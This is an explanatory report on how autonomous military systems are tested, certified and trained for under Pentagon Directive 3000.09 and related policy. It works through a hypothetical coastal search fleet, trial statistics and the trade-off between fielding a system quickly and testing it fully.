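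The National Academies also distinguishes a measure, which is the scale, from a metric, which is the threshold for judging a result. In the coastal search, the proportion of wrong recommendations that operators accept is a measure, and a limit of one in ten is a metric. Display B, at six in 20, would exceed that limit even though it is better than display A. Researchers can supply the measure, but someone responsible for the mission has to set the limit.

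## Testing, training and approval before use

A limit of one wrong acceptance in ten protects people only if someone tests operators against it before the system enters service. In 2012 the Defense Science Board found that no uncrewed autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before its release. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the equipment under realistic conditions. Engineers do developmental testing earlier to check whether the equipment works as designed.

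Within months, in November 2012, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. It replaced this in 2023 with a longer version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). The directive requires both kinds of testing, under realistic conditions, for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the services buy them. It also counts a prototype as fielded once troops put it into operational use. Untested prototypes reached Iraq and Afghanistan, but under the directive weapon prototypes must be tested first. The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, so it would not cover the four vehicles searching the coast.

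It is harder to tell how closely Pentagon projects follow the department's AI principles. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the office responsible for the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

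### What the directive requires

| Subject | What the 2023 text requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Trained operators can readily understand it, it gives feedback on the system's status, and it has clear procedures for switching functions on and off | Whether operators must see reasons, forecasts or uncertainty |
| Training | The services certify that operators are trained, and review the training periodically | How well an operator must know the system's limits |
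| Human judgment | The design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Which levels are appropriate |

The interface rules mostly concern the machine's current state and who does what, so a display could satisfy them without explaining why the machine chose a target. The directive separately calls for technology that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, but those people may be engineers rather than the operator.

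The rule on human judgment does not require a person to approve every shot. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it, so the judgment may consist of deciding when and where to activate it. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who will determine it.

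The directive specifies who decides for many autonomous weapons. Three senior officials must approve the design before formal development. Three must approve the weapon again before fielding, after verifying that the interface, doctrine and training have been shown to allow appropriate judgment. But the directive sets no threshold for "appropriate", and the deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

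Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised ones that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. A Patriot battery guarding a base would probably be exempt, even though Patriots have shot down friendly aircraft. It would still have to meet the testing and interface rules. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that no weapon had needed the senior review by 2019, and that it was unclear whether any had gone through it since. Outsiders therefore have little evidence of how strict the review is.

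The 2023 text may no longer be current. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. On 24 July, Just Security still described the update as pending. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wants the new version to cover more than the drone or missile that delivers the force. Its *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which selects targets and assigns weapons to them is itself an autonomous weapon. Under that definition, the software that coordinates a fleet would need its own tests and approval, even if every vehicle in it had already passed.

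### Guidance on testing people with machines

The directive covers what tests must establish in more detail than how to run them. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued DoD Manual 5000.101 on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The 2026 memorandum ordered officials to submit standard test methods for national security AI within 120 days, by 3 October, for White House review before any publication.

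*Secure, Robust and Scalable AI/Autonomy*, a set of slides from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, OUSD(R&E), describes a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. Operators would work with prototypes and simulations during design, and engineers would use those trials to derive requirements for trust and performance. Testers would keep trying to deceive the system from development through to deployment. Involving operators early makes sense because a confusing screen is cheaper to change before the software around it is finished. The slides only outline the programme and give no procedure or pass mark.

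NATO's 2021 AI strategy says that members' military AI should have explicit, well-defined use cases and be tested for safety, security and robustness within them throughout its life. It also calls for appropriate human-machine interaction and a way to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways. The wording closely follows the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles. Tying approval to a use case is useful because a boat that has passed its tests in open water would need new ones before it worked among rocks. However, NATO's principles set no acceptable failure rate and leave much of the certification to national procedures.

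### From the simulator to a live exercise

A test programme for the coastal system might have four stages:

| Stage | What testers do | What the stage leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | Simulate thousands of searches with different weather, tides and targets | The operator, and any fault nobody modelled |
| Operators in a simulator | Run long shifts and inject failures without warning | Real radios, motion, cold and danger |
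| Real vehicles on a closed range | Try stop commands, sensor faults and lost links, with a safety crew | Several problems at once, and an enemy |
| Live exercise | Have ordinary crews run all four vehicles at night against an opposing team | Rare failures, because there are few runs |

The cheap early stages help testers choose cases for the expensive later ones, which is also why the Orchestrator competition began with software only. If the simulated boat often loses its way where the chart is out of date, the live trial should include such a place. Before each live run, testers should write down what the simulation predicts. If the real boat behaves differently, they know to distrust the simulation's other results too.

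#### Injected failures

Testers inject a failure by causing a fault on purpose, and they record what the crew does. For example, they could feed a boat's receiver a false position that makes the boat turn towards rocks. They would log when the operator looked at the boat's screen, when the stop command went out and how much distance was left between the boat and the rocks.

Testers have to decide how often to stage failures. Suppose 20 operators each work one eight-hour shift with a single failure, and 17 save the boat. The success rate is 85 percent, but with so few results the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 62 to 97 percent. Staging 12 failures per shift would produce 240 results from the same operators, but they would soon learn to expect one every 40 minutes. Frequent failures are useful for comparing two displays, but only rare ones can show how a bored crew will perform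 in service.

#### Lost communications

A lost-link test reveals little about the operator if testers cut the radio during a routine search and the boat comes home as programmed. A harder test cuts the link just after the operator cancels the search, before the cancellation reaches the boat. Testers then record what the boat does and ask the operator what they think it is doing. They should also test a link that still works but delivers positions half a minute late, as happened to one of the OFFSET commanders.

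If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area, the directive requires it to end the engagement or obtain more input from its operator. When jamming cuts the radio link, the weapon can only end the engagement, so testers have to establish that it does.

#### Who takes part

Test crews should come from the units that will use the system and have only the training those units will receive. Developers and test pilots can show what the system is capable of, but they know how it behaves far better than an ordinary soldier will.

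The opposing team must also be free to change its methods after seeing the system, because the directive calls for confidence that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries". If the team always hides the boat under the same kind of net, developers can tune the detection software to that net and pass the test without improving much else.

### What 60 clean trials prove

If the boat's true failure rate is p, the probability that it completes 60 independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^60. At a failure rate of 10 percent, that probability is about 0.2 percent, so a boat that completes all 60 is very unlikely to have a rate that high. At 4.9 percent, it is 5 percent. Testers who see no failures in 60 trials can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 5 percent, but they cannot rule out a rate just under that, or about one failure in 20 missions.

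A handy approximation for any number of clean trials, n, is 3/n:

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The approximation is poor for very small numbers of trials, such as the ten in the first row. Showing a failure rate below 5 percent takes 59 trials if none fails, but 93 if one does.

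The test can also reject good machines. A boat with a true failure rate of 1 percent has only a 55 percent chance of completing 60 trials without a failure (0.99^60). If a perfect record is required, nearly half of such boats will therefore be rejected, or managers will be tempted to explain failures away. A better approach is to plan for a few failures from the start and run more trials.

These figures apply only to conditions like those in the trials. If only ten of the 60 trials took place in fog, the failure rate in fog could still be as high as 26 percent. Trials that share a crew, a calm week or a stretch of coast are not fully independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials.

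Live trials cannot establish very low failure rates. To show that a weapon mistakes fewer than one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, testers would need about 30,000 flights without a mistake. A computer can simulate that many in a night, but the result is only as good as the simulated radar and aircraft. If the simulation leaves out the interference that creates false tracks, it will not reveal the mistakes those tracks cause, however many flights it runs.

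### Training operators to expect the right failures

Once testers know where a machine fails, operators have to learn those failures too. The directive calls for training that teaches operators and commanders the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of a system's autonomy under realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. This is a better aim for training than explicitly building trust, which the 2012 proposal recommended. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University quoted by Military Times, likewise wants service members to recognise when they should not delegate a decision to a machine.

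Watching ten successful searches in sunshine doesn't teach an operator how the machine performs in fog. In useful training, the operator would work through the machine's known weak spots, predicting what it will do each time and then seeing what happens. For example, the operator might predict whether the camera will find a grey dinghy on wet sand, or whether the boat will stop if its receiver is wrong but its depth sounder works. A unit could require a minimum share of correct predictions before certifying anyone.

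Simulators make this practical, because instructors know the right answer and can repeat the same scenario, such as a boat sinking, every day. In a teaser for its coverage of a 2025 Army conference, Defense News reported that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, considered simulations and exercises key to trust between operators and uncrewed combat aircraft. But a simulator can mislead operators if it doesn't match the real system. If the simulated boat always responds to a stop command within a second but the real boat takes ten, operators will learn to rely on a faster response than they will get at sea.

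Training also packs many failures into a short time so that trainees can practise recovery, which may leave them thinking the machine fails more often than it does. Instructors can correct this by stating the measured failure rate and adding some long shifts in which little or nothing goes wrong. Those shifts are tedious and expensive, so they are easy to cut, but no other training is as close to what operators do most of the time.

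#### An experimental unit

The Air Force has given some of this work to the Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Its operators develop ways to use collaborative combat aircraft while engineers are still building them, first in simulators and then with live aircraft. If they find, for example, that a pilot is too busy during an attack to supervise a second wingman, there is still time to change the interface or the tactic. Courses for ordinary squadrons can then draw on their experience.

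Over time, however, such a unit becomes less representative because its members choose the tactics, talk to the engineers and remember earlier faults. This experience makes them the right people to write the training, but other people should take the final test.

### When an update arrives

Sixty trials without a failure are evidence only about the software version tested. The next version may behave differently, even in functions that nobody meant to change. The directive therefore requires new tests after changes to make sure critical safety features still work. Testers should use automated tools where they can and look for new operating states.

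An operating state is a condition the system can be in. The boat's states include searching, holding position and returning home. If an update adds a "follow a vessel" state, testers have to study how the boat behaves in that state and how it enters and leaves it. A boat that follows a vessel well might still fail to return home when the radio link drops, because nobody defined the transition between the two states. Under the directive, changes to these transitions may require a new operational test of the whole system.

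Developers can rerun all the old simulated cases overnight and save live trials for whatever is new. The human side takes longer. Suppose an operator has learned to check the detection software's reports in fog and accept the rest, and that a check catches every error. The table gives the errors per 100 reports before and after an update:

| Conditions | Reports | Errors, old version | Errors, new version |
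|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60 | 2 | 1 |
| Fog | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Low sun | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 10 | 7 |
| Left after checks in fog | | 2 | 5 |

The update raised the software's accuracy from 90 to 93 percent, but the accuracy of the operator and software together fell from 98 to 95 percent. The operator's trust was well calibrated before the update, but the operator still checks where the old version made errors. A notice that the new version is "more accurate" would be true but would make matters worse. Operators need to know that it is now weak in low sun, and to practise with it in those conditions before relying on it.

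Before approving an autonomous weapon for fielding, Pentagon officials must confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This safeguard is sensible, but each correction makes some of the earlier test evidence out of date, and AI tools will make changes more frequent. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since September 2026, that requires developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified and people to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Such a review may find a bug, but it will not show that operators still expect the system to behave as it did before the change.

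Systems that keep learning after deployment are harder to test and approve. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* warns that certification may become uncertain once such a weapon meets conditions absent from its tests, and that an enemy can manipulate what it learns from. One remedy is to freeze the software during missions and let it learn only from recordings, so that each new version goes through the usual tests before use. This gives up rapid adaptation in battle, which is the main reason to want a learning weapon.

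### Field first or test first

All this takes time. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a memo of 28 September 2026 on weapons against drones, in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. If tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials must issue interim or conditional approvals while the paperwork continues. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a corrected version in November, so some details may have changed.

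Full testing can delay a new defence so long that it leads to more deaths than it prevents. Suppose drones are killing two people a month at a base, a new defence would halve that, and full testing would take three months. Three more people would die during the wait. If there is a 10 percent chance that testing would uncover a fault that would otherwise bring down a friendly helicopter with ten people aboard, skipping the tests would kill one person on average, so the base should field the defence at once. At a busier airfield, where that chance might be 50 percent, the average would be five deaths, and the base should wait. But nobody knows the chance of a serious fault before testing, and people who want the weapon quickly have a reason to guess low. A short trial aimed at the worst possible fault would improve the estimate without taking three months.

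The memo emphasizes speed, but it also counts a delivery as a success only if operators can use the system lawfully and safely, with suitable training. Its weak point is the rule on repeated reviews, because often only a test can show whether a software update creates new risk.

CSIS gives a different reason for starting early, which is that armed forces learn by using systems. Ukraine's battle-management software, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers and grew one application at a time as soldiers asked for more. CSIS adds that Russia is learning from every engagement of its autonomous drones. American experience in Iraq and Afghanistan only partly supports this argument, because troops found valuable new uses for hurriedly fielded machines but often did not trust them.

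Feedback from the field works well for faults that are frequent, visible and survivable. Soldiers will report a confusing menu within a week, and developers can fix it. But if a fault appears once in 10,000 flights and kills a pilot, developers first hear of it after the fatal accident. Someone also has to collect the feedback. Three of the ten officials in the Government Accountability Office's survey did not know whether their systems would have continuous monitoring. Without it, developers who field a system before testing it fully may never discover the faults they missed.

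CSIS proposes experimenting with the software during training and exercises, and systematically evaluating where it fails. Troops would use the machine and report problems early, and its designers would see how inexperienced users handle it. An interim approval could then let units use the parts that have been shown to work. For instance, a coastal unit might use the boat immediately in daylight and open water, but keep it away from rocks until it had passed tests there.
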